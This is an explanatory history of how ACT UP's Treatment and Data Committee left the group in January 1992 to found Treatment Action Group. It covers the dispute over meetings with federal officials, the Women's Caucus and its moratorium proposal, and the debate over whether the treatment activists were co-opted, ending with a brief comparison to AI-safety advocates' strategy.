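# The 1992 split of Treatment Action Group from ACT UP and the charge of co-optation

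## What were ACT UP and its Treatment and Data Committee, and how did they gain access to AIDS research?

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) is a direct-action group founded in New York in March 1987 to force governments, scientists and drug companies to respond to the AIDS epidemic. Its Treatment and Data Committee (T+D) studied AIDS drugs and clinical trials, and by 1990 members were meeting regularly with the officials who ran federal AIDS research. In January 1992 the core of T+D left ACT UP and founded a smaller, invitation-only organisation, Treatment Action Group (TAG), to work only on research and treatment. Critics in ACT UP said they had been co-opted, meaning that the companies and agencies had absorbed these activists and so protected themselves from the movement's demands. Those who left replied that the movement had fought for this influence and that using it saved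 lives. People concerned about AI safety are now having a similar argument over whether to work with AI companies or protest against them.

### AIDS treatment around 1990

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune system. Once too few remain, infections that a healthy body would hold off become deadly; doctors call these opportunistic infections. When ACT UP began there was one approved drug against the virus itself, AZT, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed in March 1987 and which cost $10,000 a year. New York by then had reported over 7,000 cases of AIDS, and half of those people were dead. The drug raised hopes and the price caused outrage, and Harrington, in *AIDS Activism as Religious Cult*, a London lecture on the movement's first decade, describes the two together as what made the moment so inflammatory.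 (Mark Harrington was a leading member of T+D and later TAG's executive director.)

Two more drugs followed, ddI in 1991 and ddC in June 1992, which was only for use with AZT. Both are close chemical relatives of AZT and attack the virus at the same step in its reproduction. In the summer of 1990, ACT UP believed that no combination of the three would stop the infection, and that at best they would slow it considerably for lucky patients. According to the newsletter that printed *Storming Montréal's Palais de Congrès* (2002), a memoir by the T+D activist David Barr, nearly 30,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1989, and the National Academy of Sciences forecast more than 50,000 deaths a year by 1991.

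Activists had hoped to keep people alive on these drugs until better ones came. In late 1991 the next class, which chemists had designed specifically against HIV, did badly in trials because the virus mutated to resist it within days or weeks. "As far as I'm concerned I'm going to die," Peter Staley, another New York activist with HIV, told a San Francisco newspaper. TAG's founders, several of whom had HIV, started the group a few weeks or months after that news.

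### How ACT UP worked

ACT UP grew out of a speech by the playwright Larry Kramer. He had earlier helped found Gay Men's Health Crisis (GMHC), New York's main service organisation for people with AIDS, but left because he wanted it to turn to politics. The new group had no president, paid staff or official leaders, so Barr says anyone who led did so de facto.

"The Floor", the members' name for whoever came to the Monday night meeting, made ACT UP's decisions. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *ACT UP Meetings* describes how these meetings worked. They began at seven and often went on until eleven, in a ground-floor hall of the Lesbian and Gay Community Center on 13th Street and, for a period in 1990 and 1991 when the crowd outgrew it, in the Great Hall at Cooper Union. Members elected teams of facilitators every six months, and two facilitators ran each meeting by a loose version of Robert's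 Rules of Order, the standard American manual of parliamentary procedure. A Coordinating Committee drew up the agenda, which people then changed at the meeting. Newcomers were asked not to vote until their third meeting, according to the *Glossary of Terms* from Fight Back, a project that reconstructs the meeting of 13 March 1989.

In #MEAction's *How was ACT UP organized?*, Staley remembered up to 900 people in the room at the peak. He said that any demonstration, press release, change of structure or spending above a few thousand dollars needed a majority vote. ACT UP's guidance for people starting new chapters sets the spending limit far lower, at $100. Under either limit, the Floor kept tight control of the group's money and name. Each chapter was autonomous, so a vote in New York did not bind the San Francisco chapter.

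Majority voting mattered because consensus would have given every member a veto. Sarah Schulman, a writer who belonged to the group and later wrote its history, counts the rejection of consensus among its great contributions. In the Filter interview *What the Incredible Achievements of ACT UP Can Teach Activists Today*, she says that the only principle members had to share was "direct action to end the AIDS crisis", so people who wanted to hand out clean needles, which was very controversial in the city at the time, could do so.

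Most of the work went on outside the Monday meeting. Affinity groups of five to twenty people demonstrated together and looked after one another when police made arrests, and some stayed together for years. Committees and caucuses worked on particular subjects such as housing, the press or prisons. The New York Public Library's *ACT UP New York records* distinguishes two kinds of protest. A working group planned "actions" and the Floor approved them in advance, while "zaps" were quick protests against a single target by phone, fax or picket. According to Staley, the committees also did "all the inside work" and drafted the policies that came to the Floor. He does not list a committee's meetings with officials among the things that needed a vote. Some members later tried to halt those meetings with a moratorium.

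Talking to officials was part of the group's purpose from early on, however. *ACT UP's First Days* (Goldberg and Ball, 1997) reproduces a facilitator's opening statement from one evening. The statement includes the clause "we meet with government and public health officials" between promises to protest and to spread medical information.

### The Treatment and Data Committee and the Women's Caucus

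T+D began as the Issues Committee, and Harrington dates its formation as a specialised body to 1988–89, after ACT UP's large demonstration at the FDA in October 1988. Almost none of its members had scientific or medical training. Their slogan was "drugs into bodies", and many thought the only real hope of ending the epidemic was to find effective medicines and get them to patients. Fight Back notes that some would speak up when they felt ACT UP was putting its energy elsewhere. The committee mainly produced written plans. It issued a research agenda at the international AIDS conference in Montréal in June 1989 and a second in June 1990. In November 1990 it issued the "Countdown 18 Months Plan", a set of demands for treating and studying the main opportunistic infections.

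The Women's Caucus organised its first action in January 1988, against *Cosmopolitan* magazine, which had told heterosexual women they ran no significant risk of AIDS. (Some sources call all or part of the group the Women's Committee or Women's Action Committee.) Its members also worked on treatment, but somewhat separately from T+D, and they started from a different problem. The federal Centers for Disease Control had based its definition of AIDS largely on the illnesses of gay men. A woman dying of HIV-related pelvic disease might therefore never receive an AIDS diagnosis, or the disability benefits that went with one. Officials said they lacked the data to change the definition. The data were missing partly because researchers kept women who might become pregnant out of trials and did no pelvic examinations on the women they admitted.

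Fight Back lists twenty members for each of the two groups in March 1989, and no name appears on both lists. The lists were compiled decades later and may well have gaps, but the lack of overlap is striking because the groups met in the same hall every week and both worked on treatment. T+D was mostly, though not entirely, male. Whether ACT UP as a whole was mostly white gay men is disputed, and a review of Schulman's history in Social Policy rejects that description. But both the Women's Caucus and the Majority Action Committee, which pressed the concerns of people of colour, worked to make sure that white men were not the only people who spoke for ACT UP in public.

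Several members of these bodies reappear in the story of the split:

- Harrington joined ACT UP in 1988, five years after graduating from Harvard, and wrote and edited T+D's research agendas.
- Staley learned that he had HIV in late 1985, at 24, while he was a bond trader at JPMorgan. In *12 People on Joining ACT UP* he recalls a year as a closeted trader by day and an activist by night. He chaired the fundraising committee in 1989 and became TAG's founding director.
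- Barr handled legal matters for ACT UP's 1989 protest at City Hall and worked on treatment policy at GMHC, so he held a paid job in an established AIDS organisation throughout.
- Spencer Cox was on the committee that planned demonstrations in 1989. Barr remembers him as about twenty in 1991. He went to TAG.
- Gregg Gonsalves also went to TAG. Footage of a later forum on how to test AIDS drugs has him among the speakers, along with Maxine Wolfe.
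- Wolfe co-founded the women's group and stayed with ACT UP. When Schulman interviewed former members, Wolfe and Harrington were the two people they named most often as the group's internal leaders.

### From the FDA to the trials network

A new drug goes through laboratory tests, then small trials in people to look for side effects (Phase I), then larger trials to find out whether it works. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell it. ACT UP's early campaigns targeted this last step and brought changes. From 1989, "parallel track" let patients take some experimental drugs outside trials, and more than 25,000 people received ddI that way before the FDA approved it. The agency also came to accept early evidence from surrogate markers, which are laboratory measures such as T-cell counts, on condition that companies went on to study whether the drug helped patients. This became formally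 known as accelerated approval.

Faster FDA decisions did little good if few drugs reached the agency. In its 1990 agenda, T+D argued that each victory over the regulators moved the bottleneck to an earlier stage of drug development, toward the step from laboratory work to the first tests in humans. The committee listed sixty compounds that worked against HIV in the laboratory and were still waiting for trials.

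The AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG) largely decided which AIDS treatments to test. It was a network of researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Anthony Fauci directed the NIH institute responsible, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), and Daniel Hoth ran the programme under him. Committees of the network's leading investigators set its priorities, and an executive committee made the final decisions in closed meetings. Harrington complained in the gay press that virologists controlled the executive committee and voted money for the kind of study they themselves did. He said this led to giant trials of AZT and related drugs, while researchers on opportunistic infections were short of money. He put the ACTG's spending at more than $250 million.

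The ACTG was a harder target for a street movement than the FDA had been. John James, who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, observed that the public could easily see the FDA as the villain keeping drugs from dying people. Disputes over the NIH depended on scientific judgement, and outsiders had trouble telling whether a criticism had merit. The activists therefore wanted to be present when investigators made decisions, and they asked for voting community representatives on every ACTG committee.

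Late in 1989 members of T+D walked uninvited into an ACTG meeting. NIAID then offered a compromise, a Community Constituency Group (CCG) that would advise the network at its quarterly meetings and draw its members from the various communities with AIDS, among them gay men, racial minorities, women, drug users and people with haemophilia. The activists turned down a purely advisory role and campaigned for a year. On 21 May 1990 about a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, and police arrested 82 of them. In the end Fauci, who had practical reasons of his own for wanting activists there, overrode reluctant investigators. The ACTG opened all of its meetings, and each of the CCG's 22 members received a regular seat on one of its committees, the executive committee included. (Harrington, in *Talk About a Revolution*, a 1998 speech, remembers more than thirty members.)

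Harrington credits the demonstration with creating the CCG. Barr credits Fauci, who he says saw the value of a working relationship and proposed the group himself. The order of events partly supports both accounts. NIAID had proposed a weak version of the CCG before the march on Bethesda, but the activists got the strong version only after refusing the weak one for a year. Pressure probably won them a seat rather than just an advisory role, but it would be hard to show that pressure alone did so, since Fauci had been telling Hoth as early as 1989 to get the researchers used to the idea.

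Harrington says the federal government subsidised the CCG because community groups could not afford to send people to the meetings, let alone support the conference calls and the reading of trial protocols between them. He adds that neither the NIH nor the activists put enough into training newcomers.

### Protest followed by meetings

Harrington calls the method behind these gains the "inside-outside strategy", by which he means demonstrations followed by meetings. Protests gave officials and companies a reason to talk, and through the talks a demand became a trial rule or a drug programme. The ddI programme is the clearest example. ACT UP protested at the 1989 Montréal conference and released its proposal for parallel track there. Fauci told *The New York Times* that he agreed with it. Bristol-Myers, the maker of ddI, then phoned T+D and asked its members to help write the protocol.

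The same activists often protested against officials and worked with them in meetings. Harrington later recalled that before the NIH demonstration, Staley suggested calling Fauci and going to dinner with him, to tell him what was coming and to let him know that they still wanted a relationship in which they could argue things out. Fauci told *The New York Times* that he knew the protest's leaders well and was surprised at the "irrational" language he heard from people he had worked with in meetings. He was probably not very surprised, since both sides understood that protests and committee meetings had different audiences.

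A month later, at the international AIDS conference in San Francisco, Staley gave a plenary speech that acknowledged what the NIH had done and attacked government and industry for not doing enough. Barr spent part of that week collecting researchers' signatures on a petition to Hoffmann-La Roche, which refused to supply ddC to patients outside trials. Margaret Fischl, a leading AZT researcher, signed it, though she had seemed frightened when he ran after her in the street. ACT UP also drowned out the closing speech by the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, as Barr had proposed.

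The combination could also be a deliberate division of roles. In Florence in 1991, GMHC wanted Harvard to drop its plan for a conference in Boston because American law barred visitors with HIV. Barr's colleagues played the moderates while he warned of pandemonium in the streets, and the organisers moved the conference to Amsterdam. On the same trip, he and Harrington had a long and fairly drunken dinner with Hoth and the chair of the ACTG's executive committee, though Barr notes that such socialising was unusual.

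This access depended on ACT UP's willingness to protest and its trust in the members who met with officials. Harrington writes that after 1990 members began to question the arrangement. T+D had won more power in research than other parts of ACT UP had in their own fields, and there was still no cure. Zaps against drug companies were becoming less effective because reporters and executives had come to expect them. The women who worked on AIDS treatment had also found it much harder to get meetings with the same officials.

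## How did a dispute over meeting officials become a split in January 1992?

Maxine Wolfe, a co-founder of ACT UP's women's group, later listed what women had to do to get a single meeting with the officials who ran federal AIDS trials (quoted in Epstein's *Impure Science*, 1996). They sat in at the office of Daniel Hoth, the head of the ACTG programme, phoned constantly, and sent several letters threatening another sit-in. In June 1990 they zapped him in front of 5,000 colleagues at the international AIDS conference in San Francisco. By then, Wolfe said, men in ACT UP were routinely meeting officials at Hoth's institute, NIAID.

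Her contrast needs some qualification, because the men of T+D also had to fight for their seats at the ACTG. But their protests had led to lasting relationships with officials. Elbaz (1997), in *AIDS Activism, Communities and Disagreements*, reports that by 1990 several T+D members had received personal invitations from the director of federal AIDS research, presumably Anthony Fauci, and that this angered many people in ACT UP. (Elbaz observed the group's meetings from 1990 to 1993 and held 25 interviews with members.) The women had no such relationship with the officials and had to protest repeatedly to get even one meeting.

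The two groups had also clashed over tactics at the San Francisco conference. According to a Gay City News review of Sarah Schulman's history of ACT UP, the group voted to stop women from protesting at a plenary session. David Barr and Mark Harrington had urged the vote because they wanted to keep talking with the researchers. The women answered that research that excluded women was not valid science. Barr had himself proposed drowning out the health secretary's speech at the same conference, so he did not object to all disruption. He seems to have considered a politician a fair target but thought T+D would need the scientists the following week.

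### The conference on women, December 1990

The women's pressure on Hoth and Fauci led the two officials to hold a National Conference on Women and HIV Infection in December 1990. Epstein describes it as tense and acrimonious. Women then made up 9.8 per cent of AIDS cases by the government's count. In 1991 New York activists reported that women were only 6.7 per cent of the people in ACTG trials. They thought even the government's figure was too low, because the official definition of AIDS missed many women.

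As it closed, three of the women ran into members of T+D in the lobby of the Sheraton hotel. The men were on their way to a social event with the same officials, and the women had known nothing about it. Risa Denenberg wrote about the encounter in the gay magazine *Outweek*, where she asked readers to "imagine our fury" and called the officials "dreaded government bureaucrats". (Epstein spells her name Dennenberg.)

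T+D does not seem to have broken any rule, since committees apparently did not need the Floor's approval to meet officials. The men regarded such evenings as part of the job. The women had spent much of the year trying to make these officials listen and had just left a bad-tempered conference with them, and it looked to the women as though the men were socialising with the other side.

Similar tensions were growing in the Community Constituency Group (CCG), where many new representatives wanted to raise matters outside the ACTG's work. The established treatment activists wanted to discuss the science of trials and urged the newcomers to "get up to speed". At a conference of treatment activists just before one CCG meeting, some people called T+D's agenda a "white male" approach to health care. They meant that it dealt only with drug development and ignored questions such as who would pay for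 treatment.

In March 1991 several activists, most of them women, went to Washington to oppose ACTG 076, a trial of AZT in pregnant women. Other activists there and in New York accused them of racism. Harrington later wrote that this quarrel had damaged ACT UP's credibility and ruined the morale of many treatment activists "for a long time to come".

### The moratorium

At some point in this period, members of what Epstein calls the Women's Action Committee proposed a six-month moratorium on face-to-face meetings between ACT UP members and government officials. Elbaz describes a narrower proposal with no time limit, which would have stopped meetings only with officials who had refused to bring more women into trials and to design research specifically for women.

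A general halt would have stopped nearly everything T+D did with the government, whatever officials did in response. Elbaz's version is closer to a boycott, which officials could presumably have ended by changing their policy on women. Neither author gives the text of the proposal, so it is hard to tell which version is accurate, but both would have mainly affected T+D's meetings at the NIH.

They also do not give a date. Epstein puts the proposal after the December conference. Harrington, comparing the two episodes, treats it as coming after the fight over ACTG 076, which would mean the spring of 1991 or later. It must have come before January 1992. Epstein and Elbaz do not record a vote on it by the Floor or by any national meeting, and a national vote could not have settled the matter because each chapter was autonomous. Elbaz reports that T+D members kept having dinner with officials,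 so if the Floor ever adopted a moratorium, they ignored it.

The proposal had a practical logic, similar to that of a strike. Fauci later said he had wanted activists involved because he needed a sense of "what would play in Peoria", meaning how ordinary patients would receive his programmes. If ACT UP stopped providing that, he would have a reason to give the women some of what he had given the men. This reasoning is inferred from what each side wanted, because these accounts only outline the women's own argument. The proposal would also have made T+D's access depend for the first time on whether other parts of ACT UP were making progress.

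The ACTG met quarterly, so a six-month pause would have meant T+D missing about two rounds of the meetings where investigators discussed which studies to run. Many T+D members had HIV. Harrington wrote that HIV-negative activists had already presumed to tell the advocates of HIV-positive women of colour what to think about ACTG 076, and were now telling people with HIV "how to work to save our own lives".

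Wolfe answered this argument in a letter dated 21 April 1992. She wrote that people with HIV did not all agree on ACTG 076 or on anything else, and that it was untrue that one committee took its direction from them while the others did not. She seems right about that. ACT UP also had HIV-positive women among its members, and according to Schulman all but one of them had died by 2001. Harrington's stronger point was that a halt to meetings would have burdened the people whose drugs were under discussion, whether or not they had agreed to it. How heavy that burden would have been depends on whether six months of T+D's meetings would have brought better drugs any sooner, which nobody could have known in 1991.

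The date of Harrington's words is also a problem. Elbaz presents them as part of a letter that the men sent to the membership to oppose the moratorium, and says the split followed. But he takes the passage from Harrington's letter on ACT UP's fifth anniversary, which fell in March 1992, about two months after TAG was founded. T+D may have sent an earlier letter as well, or Elbaz may have combined two letters. Either way, Harrington had already left ACT UP when he wrote the passage, and he was partly justifying his departure.

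Harrington remained baffled by the proposal. He told Epstein several years later that as soon as T+D got the seat at the table it had fought for, "there was a faction in ACT UP that didn't want us to claim it". That was how it felt to him, but the proposal was for a six-month halt, not for giving up the seats permanently.

### The founding of TAG

Treatment Action Group's own chronology dates its split from T+D to 22 January 1992. That day the New York newspaper *Newsday* ran an article by Catherine Woodard headlined "AIDS Hit Squad Seeks More Than Attention", which the chronology calls the group's media debut. The founders must have decided to split before the paper went to press, so 22 January is probably when the split became public. The headline introduced them to New Yorkers as militants, and five days later eight of them chained themselves to trucks at the drug company Astra.

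Sources disagree about the year. Kurth (1998), in *Marked Man*, a profile of Harrington in the magazine *POZ*, puts the split in 1991. The group's own chronology and Harrington both give 1992, and the MacArthur Foundation's short biography, *About Mark's Work*, dates his membership of ACT UP from 1988 to 1992. The later year is almost certainly right. Kurth may have gone wrong by counting as TAG's first action a stunt in September 1991, when activists pulled a giant condom over the house of Jesse Helms, a senator hostile to gay rights. The activists who organised it still belonged to ACT UP at the time. The same article also places TAG's change of mind on accelerated approval two years after the split. That dispute came to a head in 1994, which implies a split in 1992.

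The number of people who left is less certain. In *Homing in on Basic Research*, an article for TAG's tenth anniversary, Harrington (2002) writes that "a dozen treatment activists" left. Other accounts put the number at about twenty. Harrington was there, but he was writing ten years later, and the larger figure may include people who joined in the first weeks. Those who left included Staley, Harrington, Gregg Gonsalves, Spencer Cox and Derek Link, who was taking part in TAG's meetings with officials by February. Epstein gives no number but says that the "core" of T+D left. This mattered most to ACT UP because T+D relied on a few people for most of its technical work.

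ACT UP's Monday meeting was open to anyone, but people could join the new group, TAG, only by invitation. Elbaz quotes a statement of the group's outlook that calls for "a family atmosphere" and a sense of being on one team, and adds, "We do not allow saboteurs or hot heads." It also complains of people who had attacked from behind or tried to impose their "social activism". This suggests that TAG's founders designed the rule mainly to keep out the arguments they had just left. The rule also meant that nobody outside the group could vote to stop its members from meeting officials.

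The invitations did not go only to white men. Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, a gay Black New Yorker of Puerto Rican descent who was worried about access to health care, received one but found the setting "unfriendly". A group that picks its members for trust and shared priorities tends to be uncomfortable for someone with different priorities, even when its members want him there.

The split was not complete. Bob Rafsky, who appeared in television coverage of the Astra protest on 4 February, belonged to both groups. ACT UP kept arguing about those who had left, and on 24 February it debated whether Staley was colluding with drug companies.

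TAG's members kept their access to officials after leaving ACT UP. On 19 February Harrington joined the ACTG's Primary Infection Committee, replacing Martin Delaney of the San Francisco organisation Project Inform. On 25 February he, Gonsalves and Link met the deputy director of the NIH's Office of AIDS Research. ACT UP had won the activists' seats by protest, but by 1992 it had no way of taking them back. Officials had evidently come to value these activists in their own right and no longer just as delegates from a large and angry organisation, which helps to explain why the moratorium had so little force.

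### Splits in other chapters

ACT UP's San Francisco chapter had already split. It brought hundreds of people into the streets for a week during the June 1990 conference and grew quickly afterwards, but broke up in the following months. The immediate argument was over procedure. San Francisco worked by consensus, which New York had rejected. According to Epstein, most commentators saw a deeper disagreement. One group, mostly gay white men with HIV, wanted above all to get "drugs into bodies". The other, which included many of the women and people of colour, also wanted to take on class inequality in American health care, and racism, sexism and homophobia in medicine and beyond. The first group left and formed a new chapter, ACT UP/Golden Gate.

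Epstein reports that similar splits soon followed in Chicago and Portland, and Elbaz adds that the Washington group also changed drastically. The accounts include little detail about how these chapters divided, so only San Francisco can be compared with New York in any depth.

The San Francisco chapter decided by consensus and the New York chapter by majority vote, yet New York divided along much the same line about a year later. Consensus may have sped up the break in San Francisco, but it cannot have caused both splits. Personal quarrels in New York cannot have caused both either, because Harrington and Wolfe had nothing to do with Golden Gate. Both cities had a group of treatment activists, many of them HIV-positive gay white men, who were making more progress with researchers than other members were making with anyone.

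Golden Gate remained a chapter of ACT UP and kept its name and tradition of street protest, while TAG gave up the name and open membership. In both cities, the people who cared most about alternative medicine ended up in the original group, and Golden Gate and TAG concentrated on drug companies and the trials network.

### Why it happened

Former members disagree even about which event was the break. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Index of Subjects Discussed in Interviews* lists 24 interviews under "The Split" and 13 under ACTG 076, and only three people appear on both lists. The first list includes Harrington, Larry Kramer, whose speech had led to ACT UP's founding, and Ann Northrop, who had handled press for ACT UP's demonstrations. Wolfe, Barr, Heidi Dorow, Tracy Morgan and others are on the second list only. An index reflects a cataloguer's choices, so this is weak evidence of what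 anyone thought. Still, it suggests that Wolfe and several others saw the 1991 fight over the trial as the important one, and TAG's founding the next January as its aftermath.

Those who left usually say they were worn out by fighting inside the group. Barr said New York had been running a participatory democracy with 900 people in the room, and "you can only do it for so long". He also said the arguments on the Floor took time and energy that T+D needed for an agenda that was succeeding. Harrington told Kurth in 1998 that the future members of TAG had been spending their time defending themselves, and he gave the same reason in his anniversary article. His view of the old group had hardened by the time he gave his London lecture on the movement's first decade. TAG printed the lecture under a headline in which he denounced the movement as "Messianic Utopianism".

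This testimony comes from one side, and most of it was given years later, but it has some independent support. Elbaz, who was in the room, describes interminable, angry discussions, committees that had turned into factions, and members who smeared one another's work. TAG's membership rule also fits, because people tired of faction fights would be likely to found a group that could keep their opponents out. But exhaustion does not explain why the fights began, or why they set T+D against the women in particular.

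In the Gay City News account, Wolfe held that TAG's members were self-serving and had betrayed ACT UP's founding idea by separating medicine from politics. Schulman, who writes that she "never took a side", sympathises with the women's frustration at men who came across as superior and disrespectful. She also argues more generally that demographics decided who got access to officials, and that access then decided each group's tactics. Men with degrees and good manners could get results at a dinner table, while the women needed four years of protest to change the official definition of AIDS. Schulman also says that ACT UP would not have made the same progress on treatment with different people at the front.

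This is the best-supported account of how the quarrel started. It explains why the dispute was over meetings, when ACT UP had many other things to argue about, and it relies mostly on undisputed facts. Wolfe listed specifically what it took to see Hoth. Rebecca Pringle Smith, another of the women, recalled hearing that Fauci preferred the men because they were "nice" and the women were not.

It does, however, combine two separate complaints. The officials decided whom to see, so the men of T+D were not responsible for Hoth's refusal to meet the women. But the men could decide whether to use their own access to help the women get a meeting. Accounts of 1990 and 1991 instead describe them urging the Floor to call off a women's protest and going out for the evening with officials the women had just been fighting. The men may also have raised the women's demands in private, but Elbaz and Epstein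 report no such effort, and the women clearly did not believe there had been one.

The dispute involved race and class as well as sex. About a third of ACT UP's members had no health insurance, so they might be unable to get a new drug even after it was approved. Moisés Agosto, who came to the movement from Puerto Rico, admired T+D's leaders and translated treatment information into Spanish. But he noticed that they could get promising drugs earlier than other people, and he eventually concluded that they had little interest in working on care for poorer communities. He found that people in those communities tended to see treatment activism as "an upper-middle class, white gay-boy thing to do".

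Epstein gives most weight to differences in knowledge. Some of the laypeople who had challenged the experts had become experts of a sort, so the division between experts and laypeople now ran through the movement. He uses Elbaz's terms to describe a gap between the "lay expert" and the "lay lay" activist. As activists moved from the FDA's rules to the design of trials, it became harder for one person to work both inside and outside the system, and people began to specialise. One activist who stayed with ACT UP remembered T+D meetings around 1990 in which the core members traded acronyms and complained of overwork while 20 or 30 others sat silently at the back. Michelle Roland, a treatment activist in the San Francisco area, remarked how much the activists resembled the scientists they were fighting: "And who are the treatment activists? Smart white men."

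Unlike the others, this argument explains why the same split appeared in several cities and why the Floor had difficulty supervising T+D. Few members could judge whether a meeting about trial design had gone well. Barr described the same problem in the CCG, where someone who had never seen a clinical trial might sit beside Harrington.

It fits the Women's Caucus less well. Several of these women had come out of the feminist health movement, and they had worked on treatment since 1988. Smith was taking pre-medical courses at Columbia. They objected to ACTG 076 as unethical and bad science, so they were arguing about the science itself. Scientific disagreement also did not always divide the group. Elbaz points out that T+D had a running feud with the committee on alternative and holistic treatments, in which each side mocked the other's idea of evidence, but it did not cause a schism. He concludes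 that the damage came from divisions of sex, race, class and HIV status, and that the group could survive quarrels over how to study the disease. He is probably right about that feud, but the holistic committee was not asking T+D to stop its meetings with officials, so the feud does not show what would have happened if it had.

Some people give despair a larger part. Deborah Gould, a sociologist who had belonged to ACT UP's Chicago chapter, makes it central to her account of the movement's decline in *Moving Politics*. Activists' despair after the disappointing drug trials of late 1991 is well documented. Theo Smart of ACT UP said that the news "was nothing short of shattering". The *San Francisco Examiner* connected the mood to the movement's divisions at the time, in a report headlined "Activists Despondent and the Movement Is Splintering". In 2002, Harrington recalled that TAG was founded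 in a year when leaders were falling ill and dying and the treatments in sight looked poor. Scott Slutsky, a member of TAG, died in May 1992.

Despair over those trial results cannot have started the quarrel in New York. The encounter at the Sheraton and the fight over ACTG 076 came earlier, and the moratorium probably did too. San Francisco had split roughly a year before the results, at the end of a summer of successful protest. But despair may well explain why T+D's core left in January 1992 instead of waiting for tempers to cool, since several of them expected to die before better drugs arrived.

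## What did the critics mean by elitism and co-optation, and what did those who left reply?

T+D's critics often made two complaints at once. The charge of elitism was that a few people with the right knowledge and manners were making decisions for the rest of the movement. The charge of co-optation was that the treatment activists' relations with the government and the drug companies had made them compliant. A group can be guilty of one and not the other, since a few secretive activists may still bargain hard with an agency, and a large democratic organisation may vote to accept a worthless advisory seat. In TAG's case, the evidence of elitism is much stronger than the evidence of co-optation, and some of it comes from David Barr, one of the people who left.

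### What co-optation means

The sociologist Philip Selznick brought the term "co-optation" into the study of organisations with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The book is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams in the rural South and had promised to work in partnership with local people. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off threats to its stability or survival. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on his influence, still builds on the concept.

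Selznick described two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation openly gives outsiders a role, such as places on an advisory committee, because it needs to look legitimate or needs help reaching the public. The outsiders share responsibility but get little power. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly yields some real power to outsiders who are strong enough to hurt it. The TVA did this with the region's established farming interests, and Selznick argued that it changed several policies to suit them, so on his account the institution may change as much as its critics do.

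Co-optation has since acquired a looser meaning. *Co opt*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes informal co-optation as a group's absorption of a smaller or weaker one with related interests. Selznick meant nearly the reverse, a process in which a strong outsider gains a share of the institution. TAG's critics in ACT UP mostly had the newer meaning in mind. The entry also gives an older meaning, in which the members of a body choose its new members. TAG admitted people by invitation, so it recruited by co-optation in that sense.

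William Gamson, another sociologist, proposed a test for co-optation based on its results. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American protest groups and asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, for example by consulting it or giving its members positions. He also asked whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. The two answers together give four possible outcomes.

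| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

On this definition, a co-opted group is accepted as a participant but gains nothing from it. Goldstone (2004) points out that Gamson counted a group's move from outsider to accepted participant as a form of success, even without gains in policy. ACT UP's critics, however, objected precisely to acceptance without gains.

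T+D clearly won acceptance, but whether it won new advantages depends on whom it was meant to serve. People with HIV who wanted drugs sooner had gained parallel track and faster approval by 1992, which was close to a full response. Women with HIV gained a wider official definition of AIDS in 1993 from officials who had never been receptive to their advocates, which is nearer to pre-emption. Members who wanted health care for everyone gained neither access to officials nor the policy they wanted. Maxine Wolfe and Mark Harrington could therefore agree on most of the facts and still put T+D in different cells of the table, because they disagreed about whose movement it was.

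### Capture, compromise and influence

A captured regulator or watchdog serves the interests of those it is meant to check, which goes further than co-optation, since a co-opted critic may only go quiet. T+D had itself accused the ACTG of something like capture. Elbaz reports that activists found many of the investigators who ran federal trials also had consulting contracts with drug companies. The activists called this a conflict of interest, and the researchers called it a way to improve communication between public and private science. To show that TAG was captured, a critic would need a pattern of cases in which it sided with an agency or a company against people with AIDS and its stated reasons did not explain the choice.

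A compromise calls for less suspicion than co-optation, because each side knows what it wanted, what it gave up and what it received, and either can walk away if the other breaks the agreement. The campaign for the Community Constituency Group (CCG) looks like a compromise, since the activists spent a year refusing seats without power and then accepted better ones.

Influence means that an institution did something it would not otherwise have done, and the evidence for it is a decision that changes after outsiders have argued for the change. Epstein gives a good example from October 1990, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed two articles on how to test AIDS drugs. In one, the biostatistician David Byar and several prominent colleagues called for looser entry rules and for patients to help plan trials. In the other, Thomas Merigan, an ACTG investigator, argued that researchers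 should never deny trial participants treatment for opportunistic infections. Activists had been demanding all of this. Few of the ideas were new, and many were already standard in cancer research, but Byar remarked that if AIDS researchers knew this, "they weren't using it".

If activists were co-opted, officials would give them seats without changing their own decisions. The activists would drop demands soon after gaining access, without giving a new reason, and would stop criticising in public what they had once protested against.

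ACT UP's shrinking after 1992 is weak evidence for or against the charge of co-optation. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) lists co-optation as one cause of a movement's decline, alongside repression, success, failure and absorption into the mainstream. By the early 1990s ACT UP had also lost many of its members to AIDS.

### Why Fauci let the activists in

Anthony Fauci involved activists partly because he wanted to know how ordinary patients would receive his programmes. At the 1990 conference in San Francisco, he also told researchers that some activists were better informed about trials than many scientists could imagine, and that scientists "do not have a lock on correctness". According to an account that Epstein cites, he had told Daniel Hoth the year before to reassure the investigators that Harrington and Jim Eigo, another T+D member, were "good guys" who could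 follow the science. One investigator worried about holding a serious discussion in front of somebody who thought Peptide T, an unproven drug, was "the greatest thing since sliced bread".

Critics have emphasized a third reason most. According to another history, by Arno and Feiden, which Epstein quotes, Fauci wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric in exchange for the seats. Fauci said that people trying to get into the system might have to modify "some of their activist modes", though they need not become "Uncle Toms".

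The remark does show that he hoped for calm. In Selznick's terms, this was a motive for formal co-optation, because he was admitting critics partly to make them less of a threat. The remark is weaker evidence of a plan to neutralise them, because it was conditional and he made it after the events, to authors who were writing about them. He also granted the seats after the mass arrests on his own campus, so he was not rewarding good behaviour.

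Fauci and Hoth had also wanted the CCG to represent a wide range of communities. Epstein leaves open whether they meant to dilute the influence of the gay male activists or simply thought a broad group was good politics. If they meant to dilute it, they were trying to weaken T+D, which would fit badly with the critics' picture of an agency that had found some agreeable men and wanted to keep everyone else out.

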